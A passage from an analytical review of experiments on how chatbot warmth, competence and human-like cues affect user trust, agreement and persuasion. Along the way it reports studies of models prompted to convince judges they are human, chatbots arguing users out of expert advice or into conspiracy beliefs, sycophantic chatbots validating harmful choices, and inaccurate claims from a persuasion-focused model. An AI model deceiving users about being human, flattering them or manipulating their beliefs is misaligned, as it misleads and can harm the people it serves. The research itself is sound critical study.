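
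### Does feeling understood produce the trust?

Kadambi and colleagues asked how well the chatbot could take the user's perspective or understand their intent. They did not measure rapport itself, but this rating is close to the "feeling understood" part of it. The warm prompts raised the rating by 1.33 points, while the cognitive empathy prompts, which told the model to understand the user in this way, raised it by only 0.31. Yet the two kinds of prompt raised trust by similar amounts (0.60 and 0.50). If trust came mainly from feeling understood, the warm prompts should have raised it much more than the cognitive empathy prompts did.

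Perceived competence looks like a better explanation. The warm prompts made the chatbot seem slightly more competent as well as much warmer, and the competent prompts also made it seem warmer, by 0.86 points. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose trust rises by *w* for each point of perceived warmth and by *c* for each point of perceived competence. The warm prompts raised perceived warmth by 2.83 points, so the results for the two kinds of prompt give two equations:

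- warm prompts: 2.83*w* + 0.40*c* = 0.60
- competent prompts: 0.86*w* + 2.97*c* = 2.31

The solution is *w* ≈ 0.11 and *c* ≈ 0.75. By these estimates, about half of the 0.60-point gain in trust from the warm prompts came from the chatbot seeming more competent. Perceived competence can also account for the whole effect of the cognitive empathy prompts, which raised it by 0.80 points. That increase predicts a gain in trust of about 0.60 points, slightly more than the 0.50 that Kadambi and colleagues observed. So people may trust a chatbot more when it infers their state of mind only because its answers are more relevant.

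This calculation has the same weakness as Sun and Wang's mediation analysis. Participants gave all the ratings together, so a good overall impression could have raised several at once.

The wording of the prompts also complicates the results. The warmth prompt described warmth as associated with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity". The model was therefore told to appear trustworthy as well as friendly, which may explain some of the gain in trust. The prompts also linked competence with confidence, so the competent versions may have sounded more confident as well as giving better answers.

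Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence for human-likeness (p = .154), trust or frustration, so their data do not show that warmth has a different effect in an incompetent chatbot. These results give little support to their claim that a chatbot with high warmth and low competence seemed less human and caused more frustration, a pattern they connect to worries about sycophancy.

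The topic of conversation had a clearer effect. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. In the warmth and competence group, people rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.09 on the two personal topics and 3.32 on the two factual ones. They also felt closer to it (2.51 against 1.68), but their trust did not differ significantly. With fewer than 60 people split between the topics, a moderate difference in trust could easily have gone undetected. Still, this is a second case in which a chatbot seemed more human without a matching rise in trust.

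### What makes a chatbot seem human

Warmth may not be the most effective way to seem human. The clearest evidence comes from a version of the Turing test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 of these games, of up to five minutes each, with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. They told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. Some models also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

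| System | Judged human with the persona prompt | Judged human without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA (a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) | not tested | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate to 73 per cent. Since the judge always chose between the machine and a real person, this means that judges picked GPT-4.5 over the human almost three times out of four. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models and kept the one that worked best, so the persona prompt was not a typical one.

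Judges mostly explained their choices by how the other party wrote. Linguistic style, such as a typing error, accounted for 27 per cent of the reasons, and the course of the conversation, such as how smoothly it flowed, for another 23 per cent. They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. One judge even chose a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes like a person would.

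This persona is not especially warm, and an introvert who types in slang could be quite unfriendly and still pass as human. Jones and Bergen did not measure trust, but the cues that worked in their test seem unlikely to raise performance trust. Spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge make a witness seem human, but they would be reasons to doubt an adviser. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that competence did not increase human-likeness.

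The Turing test also measures a different kind of humanness from the other experiments. Its judges might believe they were talking to a person, whereas Kadambi and colleagues told all their participants that they were talking to an AI. Someone can rate a chatbot as very human-like while knowing it is an AI. Most users of commercial chatbots know they are talking to an AI, so we learn more about them from experiments that disclose it.

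### More human, but not more trusted

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans ask an imitation language model 20 fixed questions. Half of the participants only read the answers, and the others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The scripted answers were the same for everyone except for the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

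The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point out of 25, and made its answers seem more accurate. It had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall or on whether they would check its answers elsewhere. Saying "I" had no general effect on any of these measures, though it made answers about medicines seem more accurate and answers about careers less accurate. Two years later, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated these comparisons with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to Google Research, the voice again made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate, and "I" again had no general effect.

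The 2024 experiment also shows that a correlation between humanness and trust does not establish that making a system seem more human increases trust. People who rated the system as more human-like also rated it as much more trustworthy, but when the experimenters made it seem more human by adding a voice, its trustworthiness rating did not detectably change. Part of the correlation was built into the measure, because the human-likeness score included a rating of the system's competence.

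*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of whether human-like design raises trust. Its main experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants talked to GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food, knowing it was an AI.

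The researchers independently varied two sets of cues, presentation and sociability. One presentation had a human name and icon, emojis, informal language and uneven response times, while the other had a robot icon and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version stuck to facts and the task.

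People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale when it had both sets of human-like cues than when it had neither. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. The cues did not change how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed.

To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each person 100 points worth real money. The participant could send any number of them to the AI, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, or more. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either, although people sent more messages to the human-like version (d = 0.25).

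However, the researchers told participants in the game that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, and a partner like that would keep everything it received. Sending points was therefore a bet on the AI's fairness, which is closer to moral trust than to performance trust. The warning may also have outweighed any effect of a friendly tone. The survey is a useful check because one question asked whether people trusted the AI's information to be correct.

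### Why one experiment found an effect and the other did not

Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth raised trust, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design, including warmth, did not. The simplest explanation is that the change in the second experiment was weaker. The warm prompts in the first experiment raised human-likeness by 22 per cent of the scale's full range, while the sociable cues alone in the second raised it by about 5 per cent. GPT-4o is personable by default, so even the factual version in the second experiment was probably much warmer than a chatbot told to show minimal warmth. If warmth matters mainly at the cold end, as the early gains in the first experiment imply, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a part of the range where it matters little.

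Perceived competence may also explain the difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people's view of the AI's competence and goals stayed the same, and that this is why trust did not rise. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, the warm chatbot seemed more competent, which by the calculation above could account for about half of its effect on trust.

A third difference is that the students compared nine versions of the chatbot, while each participant in the six-country experiment was given only one. Differences in tone are much more obvious side by side. The six-country design is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely try a cold and a warm version of the same product in quick succession. It is therefore the better guide for someone deciding how friendly to make an already polite chatbot.

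Opposite effects could still cancel out in the average. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust and made people more inclined to use the AI again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, human-like presentation without the sociable manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity because they are more familiar with human-like machines. But even the most human-like version did not seem significantly more human to Japanese participants, so they may have disliked the emojis or the delays.

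These national results are exploratory, with only about 100 people in each group. The researchers compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If none of the effects were real, about five would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. The results justify repeating the experiment in Brazil and Japan, but are not strong evidence about either country.

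Some human-like behaviour seems to lower trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested behaviours typical of AI companions in an American sample. Claims about having a relationship with the user reduced ratings of likability, human-likeness, trust based on feelings and trust based on judgement. Reminders that the system is an AI also lowered likability and trust based on judgement. The effects were mostly small. They were significant among women but not among men, which does not by itself show that the sexes differ. People may find it presumptuous for a chatbot to call itself their friend, even if they like a friendly manner.

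### What a rating can and cannot show

All but one of these trust measures use short, general survey questions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses a typical set. Its trust scale has the items "I am confident in the chatbot", "The chatbot is reliable" and "I can trust the chatbot". The four items on its warmth scale describe the chatbot as kind, friendly, warm and sociable. Someone who enjoyed the conversation could agree with all seven statements without considering whether any of the chatbot's answers were correct.

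Kadambi and colleagues' data show signs of a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others. Their competent prompts raised ratings of how far the chatbot shared the user's feelings by 0.45 points, although competence has no obvious connection with sharing feelings. If an impression of competence can raise ratings of emotional qualities, liking a warm chatbot could also raise ratings of trust. A rise of 0.6 points on a single question is small enough that a halo effect could explain much of it.

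Participants may also guess what an experiment is about. Students who use a cheerful chatbot, then a cold one, then a cheerful but unhelpful one, and rate warmth, competence and trust after each, can probably work out what the researchers are varying. Some will give the answers they think make sense. This matters less when each person sees only one version, as in the six-country experiment.

Asking people about a trait can lead them to attribute it to an AI. In a first study with 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants to rate GPT-4o on a list of human attributes, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious. But when asked in an open question what had made the chatbot feel human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. The flow of the conversation was mentioned by 32 per cent, how well the chatbot understood their perspective by 24 per cent,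 and its response speed by 23 per cent. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the answers, and even the human coders often disagreed about the categories. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned warmth, even though warm prompts had a large effect on how human the chatbot seemed in the experiment with students. Perhaps people react to warmth without noticing it, or perhaps a warm prompt also makes the conversation flow better and people notice the flow.

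*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares people's trust in a chatbot before and after they talked to it, a design that adds further problems. The researchers built the chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as decency and vibrancy. Sixty people set the sliders to their liking and talked to it about stress, a nightmare and leading a team. Average trust rose significantly, from 3.57 to 3.85 on a five-point scale. The researchers attribute the rise partly to the chatbot's competence and partly to its human-like warmth.

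The first score, though, measured trust in automated agents in general, while the second measured trust in this particular chatbot. The second could therefore be higher even if using the chatbot didn't change anyone's trust in either.

Even with the same questions both times, the comparison could not isolate the effect of tone. There was no control group with a fixed, neutral chatbot, so the rise could have come from useful advice, growing familiarity with the system or the pleasure of being in control. Participants also chose the personality themselves, so the people with warm chatbots were those who wanted one. A quarter of participants reported that moving the sliders made little difference. To measure the effect of tone, the researchers would have had to assign the slider settings at random and keep the content of the advice the same.

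Ratings also cannot show whether trust is well calibrated. The students were probably right to trust the competent chatbot 2.3 points more, at least if it gave better answers, but it is unclear whether the extra 0.6 points for warmth were justified.

Cohn and colleagues' older experiment comes closer to an answer because it used the same scripted text in speech and in writing. When people rated the spoken answers as more accurate, the quality of the answers could not explain the difference. But this does not show that listeners trusted the system too much. If readers were too sceptical, the voice may have brought listeners' judgments closer to the truth, though for a bad reason. To find out, the experimenters would have needed to compare the ratings with the answers' actual accuracy.

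## Experiments on tone: what users decide and believe

A friendly tone seems to have little effect on what people decide, and experiments conflict on whether it makes a chatbot more or less persuasive. They also give little reason to think that a friendly tone works by raising trust. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026). In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth on its own made an assistant less persuasive, and tone had no detectable effect on decisions.

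### Agreeing with wrong answers

In the first experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. The researchers randomly varied which three. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

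Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. They produced the warm answers by having the model rewrite the neutral ones, so that only the style would differ. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web or ask other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

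The researchers analysed the results with logistic models, which express an effect as a change in the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 0.72, for example, multiplies the odds by e^0.72, or about 2.1. These are the effects of having the warm chatbot:

| Outcome | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
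| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |
| Answering correctly, all questions | 0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

If someone had a 50 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, doubling the odds would raise that chance to about 67 per cent. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.9.

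Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, but their data also fit a simpler explanation, that warmth increases agreement whether the chatbot is right or wrong. The coefficients for wrong and right answers are almost the same, though they fall on either side of the 5 per cent significance threshold. If the simpler explanation is correct, the effect of warmth on accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. This one was right half the time, so the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. With a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, warmth would make people more accurate on average, but they would still be more likely to accept its mistakes.

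People agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers but did not become significantly less accurate. One reason is that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the other two wrong ones.

The main result is fairly weak. Only one of the five p-values in the table is below .05, and a value of .030 is not very surprising among that many tests. The models also adjust for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its tone may have affected the ratings. If warmth raised trust, adjusting for trust would hide part of warmth's effect. Simply comparing how often the two groups agreed with the chatbot would avoid this problem.

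Tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere and more likely to accept wrong answers. Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher agreed more with wrong answers (by 0.71), about the same increase as with the warm chatbot.

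### Whether the influence was subconscious

Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as subconscious. Their main evidence is that only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers. Three of the seven said warmth made them trust the chatbot more, and four mentioned it as a negative.

This is weak evidence, because the question was not about tone and people usually give only the reasons they consider most relevant. People who used the neutral chatbot also had no unusual friendliness to mention. By the same reasoning, trust would be subconscious too, because it strongly predicted agreement but 149 people did not say whether they generally trusted chatbots.

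Participants did notice the tone, rating the warm version of the chatbot 5.66 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral one 4.78. They may not have noticed that the tone influenced them, but the researchers would have needed to ask them directly to find out. The researchers could also have warned half of the participants that a friendly tone can be persuasive, then checked whether the effect shrank.

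The researchers suggest that warmth sways people when they are uncertain, for example because a website contradicts the chatbot. This is plausible, but the effect should then be larger when the chatbot is wrong, since other sources are more likely to contradict it. The effects for right and wrong answers were about equal. The experiment did not vary uncertainty directly, so it cannot show whether the explanation is correct.

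### An assistant that argued against experts

The second experiment, *Personalized to Persuade*, used a question with no right answer. The 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, they answered both questions again.

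The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the researchers varied two features of how it presented them. The warm versions praised the user's questions ("Great question") and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the user's work, studies or hobbies, after saying that they were doing so. With about 100 people in each group, the results were:

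| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone weakened this effect by 7.7 points (p = .022, after adjusting for differences between participants), and tailoring alone weakened it by about as much. The assistant with both features was not significantly less persuasive than the plainest one.

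Praise and emojis may have made the assistant look as if it was trying to sell something, or made it seem less competent in a formal setting. The first explanation resembles the suspicion that Sun and Wang found when a chatbot combined praise with agreement. But neither easily explains why warmth did no harm when the assistant also tailored its arguments. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit a friendly style and clash with a neutral one, but they did not test this.

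The experiment does not establish that warmth makes AI less persuasive. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.9 points, which was not significant (p = .431). Warmth alone reduced it by 7.7 points, but the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 10 points or larger. When a significant effect is smaller than an experiment can reliably detect, the estimate tends to be too large.

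Among people who had first approved the budget, 57.0 per cent switched to rejecting it after talking to a warm assistant and 57.1 per cent after talking to a neutral one. A rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which rules out a large effect of tone on decisions but not a modest one.

The assistant seems to have had a considerable effect whatever its style. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so people moved towards the assistant's position much more often than away from it. However, the experiment had no comparison group without an assistant, and some people may have switched because they had more time to think. The scenario also had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether following the assistant was a mistake.

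### Testing the path through trust

In the chain proposed earlier, friendly cues change decisions by first raising trust. Mediation analysis tests this by dividing a cue's effect into an indirect part, which runs through trust, and a direct part, which does not. Researchers estimate the indirect effect by multiplying how much the cue changes trust (usually called *a*) by how much the outcome changes with trust when the cue stays the same (*b*). Adding the direct effect gives the total effect.

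Yazan and colleagues measured two kinds of trust. They called one emotional trust, meaning how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. They called the other competent trust, but its questions asked whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and had integrity, so it is closer to moral trust than to performance trust. These are the effects of warmth on the fall in confidence in the experts, in standardised units:

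- indirect effect through emotional trust: 0.009 × −0.200 ≈ −0.002
- indirect effect through moral trust: −0.025 × 0.196 ≈ −0.005
- total indirect effect: −0.007
- direct effect: −0.150
- total effect: −0.150 − 0.007 = −0.157

Without tailoring, the warm assistant was about 7.5 points less persuasive than the neutral one on the 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Trust accounted for only about 0.3 of a point of this total effect, and that indirect effect was not significant (p = .418). Tone had no significant total effect on the budget decision, and no detectable effect through trust.

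The model may slightly underestimate the role of trust because it averages the effect of warmth on trust across the tailored and untailored assistants. Among the untailored ones alone, warmth lowered moral trust by 0.22 points. In the model, each point of moral trust is associated with 3.5 points of persuasion, so this drop could account for about 0.8 points of the effect on persuasion. Most of the effect would still have to come from something else.

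The indirect effect was small mainly because *a*, the effect of warmth on trust, was close to zero. The researchers randomly assigned people to the warm or neutral assistant, so the lack of a detectable difference in trust between the groups is fairly good evidence that warmth did not change trust much.

The evidence on *b* is much weaker, because the experiment didn't assign people to trust the assistant. Participants also rated their trust after making the final decision, so the decision could have affected the rating, rather than the other way round as the analysis assumes. For example, someone who had just rejected the experts' budget might rate the assistant as honest to feel better about having listened to it.

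Measuring trust before the decision would prevent this, but trust and persuasion could still share a cause. Some people may find the assistant's arguments convincing, and this may lead them both to trust it and to change their minds. Trust and persuasion would then be correlated even if trust had no effect on anyone's opinion. If warmth also raised trust for a separate reason, the analysis would wrongly show that warmth persuaded people through trust. The same problem limits Sun and Wang's mediation results.

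The two kinds of trust also had opposite relationships with persuasion. People with more moral trust lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust lost less. This may not mean that feeling comfortable with an AI protects people from it. Each estimate compares people who differ on one trust score but match on the other. There are few such people because the two scores were closely related, so small differences among them can strongly affect the result.

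### Less trust, but no smaller donations

An experiment on charitable giving shows that a correlation between trust and behaviour can be misleading. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people in the EU and UK talked for three minutes to a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. None of these traits is quite the same as warmth or coldness, although an optimistic chatbot that uses many words like "wonderful" probably sounds friendlier than one that dwells on suffering. After the conversation, participants chose how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

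Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions of the chatbot (p = .07). The pessimistic versions raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, at the edge of significance (p = .05), but the difference explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in donations. People nevertheless trusted the pessimistic versions less, by 0.22 points, and thought them less competent, by 0.37 points.

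Among individual participants, each extra point of trust was associated with donating €0.97 more, and each extra point of perceived competence with donating €0.92 more. If these links were causal and nothing else changed, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92), but they raised at least as much. Either trust has less effect on donations than the correlation suggests, or pessimism increased donations in some other way that offset the lost trust.

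Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic chatbots put people in a bad mood, and that people donated to feel better. Participants did report feeling worse after talking to these chatbots, but the researchers did not test whether feeling worse led them to donate. The pessimistic messages also differed in content, not just tone. They focused on loss and death and never mentioned hope, which could make the charity's work seem more urgent.

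The researchers also asked people how close they felt to the chatbot, which is the nearest measure to perceived rapport in these three experiments. Each extra point of closeness went with €1.00 more in donations. Again, it is unclear whether closeness caused the donations. People who cared about wildlife may have felt closer to a chatbot that seemed to share their concern, and they would probably have donated anyway.

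The experiment is a limited test of decisions because nobody gave away their own money. Some combinations of chatbot styles were also hard to recognise. In a separate check with 193 people, only about a quarter of those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised it as submissive.

### What makes AI persuasive

Larger studies suggest that the content of an AI's message matters more than how the AI relates to the user. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group's.

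The researchers gave the models eight instructions on how to persuade. The basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.34 points. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, the most of the eight. The instruction closest to building rapport was deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters. It did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

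Personalisation, such as giving the model the person's opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average. Similarly, tailoring the explanations in the Harborview experiment did not make the assistant more persuasive than the plain version.

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between conditions. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. A model told to use evidence may also organise its case better or sound more certain, so the additional claims may not be the only cause of the increase in persuasion.

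When told to focus on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims, but only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. The errors may instead result from trying to make so many claims. A neutral reply packed with statistics may therefore pose a greater risk to users than a friendly one with few facts.

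Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that persuasion depends mostly on evidence. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to talk people out of a conspiracy belief, with 1,297 participants. The conversations still reduced belief when the model was concise, when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They failed only when the model had to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

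None of the manipulations named in the study's abstract specifically removed rapport. But David Rand, one of the researchers behind the original work on these conversations, described such a test in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). He said that in a follow-up, telling the model to leave out the rapport-building and just present facts worked equally well. This test may be the same as the facts-only version in *Just the facts*. If so, rapport was unnecessary for this kind of persuasion, though the result does not show whether rapport would help a chatbot with little evidence to offer.

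An AI does not need to seem human to persuade people. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not participants thought they were talking to one.

Arguments can persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were undecided about, and found that it could also persuade people to believe them. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed people's political views, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

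### Why tone sometimes matters

Given these findings, tone probably doesn't have a large effect on beliefs when a chatbot also gives substantial arguments, but it could still matter in other situations. The conflicting results on warmth may partly reflect differences in how researchers made the chatbots warm.

Both of Yazan and colleagues' experiments used surface cues, such as emojis and compliments about the question. Warmth that shows understanding of the user's situation might have a different effect. But in Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined quarrels, replies with emotion and a sense of personal connection made no significant difference to how much people thought they were in the right.

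The differences in warmth were also small. In both experiments, participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth above the midpoint of the seven-point scale (4.78 and 4.49), and the warm versions scored only about 0.9 points higher. That is about a third of the gap in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, which included a deliberately cold chatbot. Yazan and colleagues therefore tested the effect of adding warmth to a chatbot that people already found fairly friendly, and their results are of little use for predicting the effect of making a chatbot cold.

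People may also rely more on tone when they have little other information. In the quiz, participants often had to choose between brief, conflicting answers on topics they knew little about, so a friendly manner could act as a tiebreaker. In the Harborview experiment, everyone could compare the experts' reasons with the assistant's objections, so tone had less opportunity to influence them. The assistant was also openly encouraging people to reconsider expert advice, which gave them more reason to question why it was so friendly.

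The low stakes could have affected the results in either direction. Participants could earn at most 60 pence from their quiz answers, and their decisions in the other two experiments had no effect on their own money. With a real medical or financial decision, people might be more careful and pay less attention to tone, or they might be more anxious and find a reassuring manner harder to resist. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, so a pleasant manner can still influence people when the subject is important.

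## Studies that follow users for weeks

Over several weeks, people can grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less and finding it no more helpful. Single-session experiments can't detect these changes because they measure only first impressions.

Users' first impressions of a chatbot may pass quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion (a chatbot they used for company) also talked to an unfamiliar chatbot over one month. Their ratings of the two chatbots converged on some measures, starting at about the third conversation. These people had already bonded with one chatbot, so others may take longer.

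### Attachment and trust

Attachment is an emotional bond with a system, which people show by missing the system or being sad to lose it. Attachment and trust can occur separately. Someone can miss a chatbot whose advice they ignore, or trust a tax program for years and feel nothing when the company withdraws it.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of people's conversations with AI companions, treats emotional dependence and "parasocial trust" (trust within a one-sided relationship) as separate categories. Emotional dependence appeared alongside harm to the user 25 times, and parasocial trust did so 21 times. One participant told her chatbot she felt guilty for not spending more time with it, a feeling unrelated to its accuracy. Others came to treat their companion's judgement as reliable, and some then depended on it for advice.

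Attachment and trust may still grow together. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews a 2022 qualitative study in which people's relationships with chatbots deepened over time in both trust and self-disclosure. But people who lose trust in a chatbot have less reason to keep using it, so long-term users may be mostly those whose trust held up. Random assignment reduces this problem.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

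In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States and 12,766 conversations. Their sycophantic chatbot actively affirmed users' views and reasoning, while a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Both ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. Because language models tend to agree with users, the researchers made a second request to the model to remove any remaining validation from the neutral replies.

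In the first study, 228 people said what support they wanted, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from a close person than from AI | How much more the sycophantic chatbot gave than the neutral one |
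|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information | not significant | not significant |

The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave people more of what they mainly want from friends and family, but it did not give them more information. In the third study, 592 people talked through a problem with a chatbot and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26).

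The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, who as a group matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

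Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They favoured people over the chatbot, but users of the sycophantic chatbot did so by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral one (d = 0.19, p = .034). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 vs. 5.70, d = 0.20, p = .022), though they spent about as much time with others as users of the neutral one did.

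These effects are small. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome. Ordinary chatbots already agree a lot, so switching from one of them to a sycophantic chatbot would probably have even smaller effects.

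The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to have built up slowly. It is also hard to tell how far participants' preferences moved from their starting point, because the first survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the later ones asked about the participant's own chatbot.

Feeling understood seems to be part of the explanation. In separate mediation analyses, it accounted for 59 per cent of the effect on advice-seeking, perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48 per cent, and good mood for 34 per cent. These shares total 141 per cent, so they must overlap, and people who felt understood probably also rated helpfulness and mood highly. Greater certainty did not explain the effect. This is some of the better evidence that agreement makes people favour an AI adviser by increasing perceived rapport, although the researchers could not randomly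 assign people to feel understood.

Satisfaction may have fallen because users compared other people with the chatbot. Those with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. The two groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, so the gap was smaller mostly because users felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot.

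Another possibility is that the sycophantic chatbot turned users against the people they had described. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This adds to the suspicion that disapproval caused some of the large effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two experiments measured somewhat different judgements.

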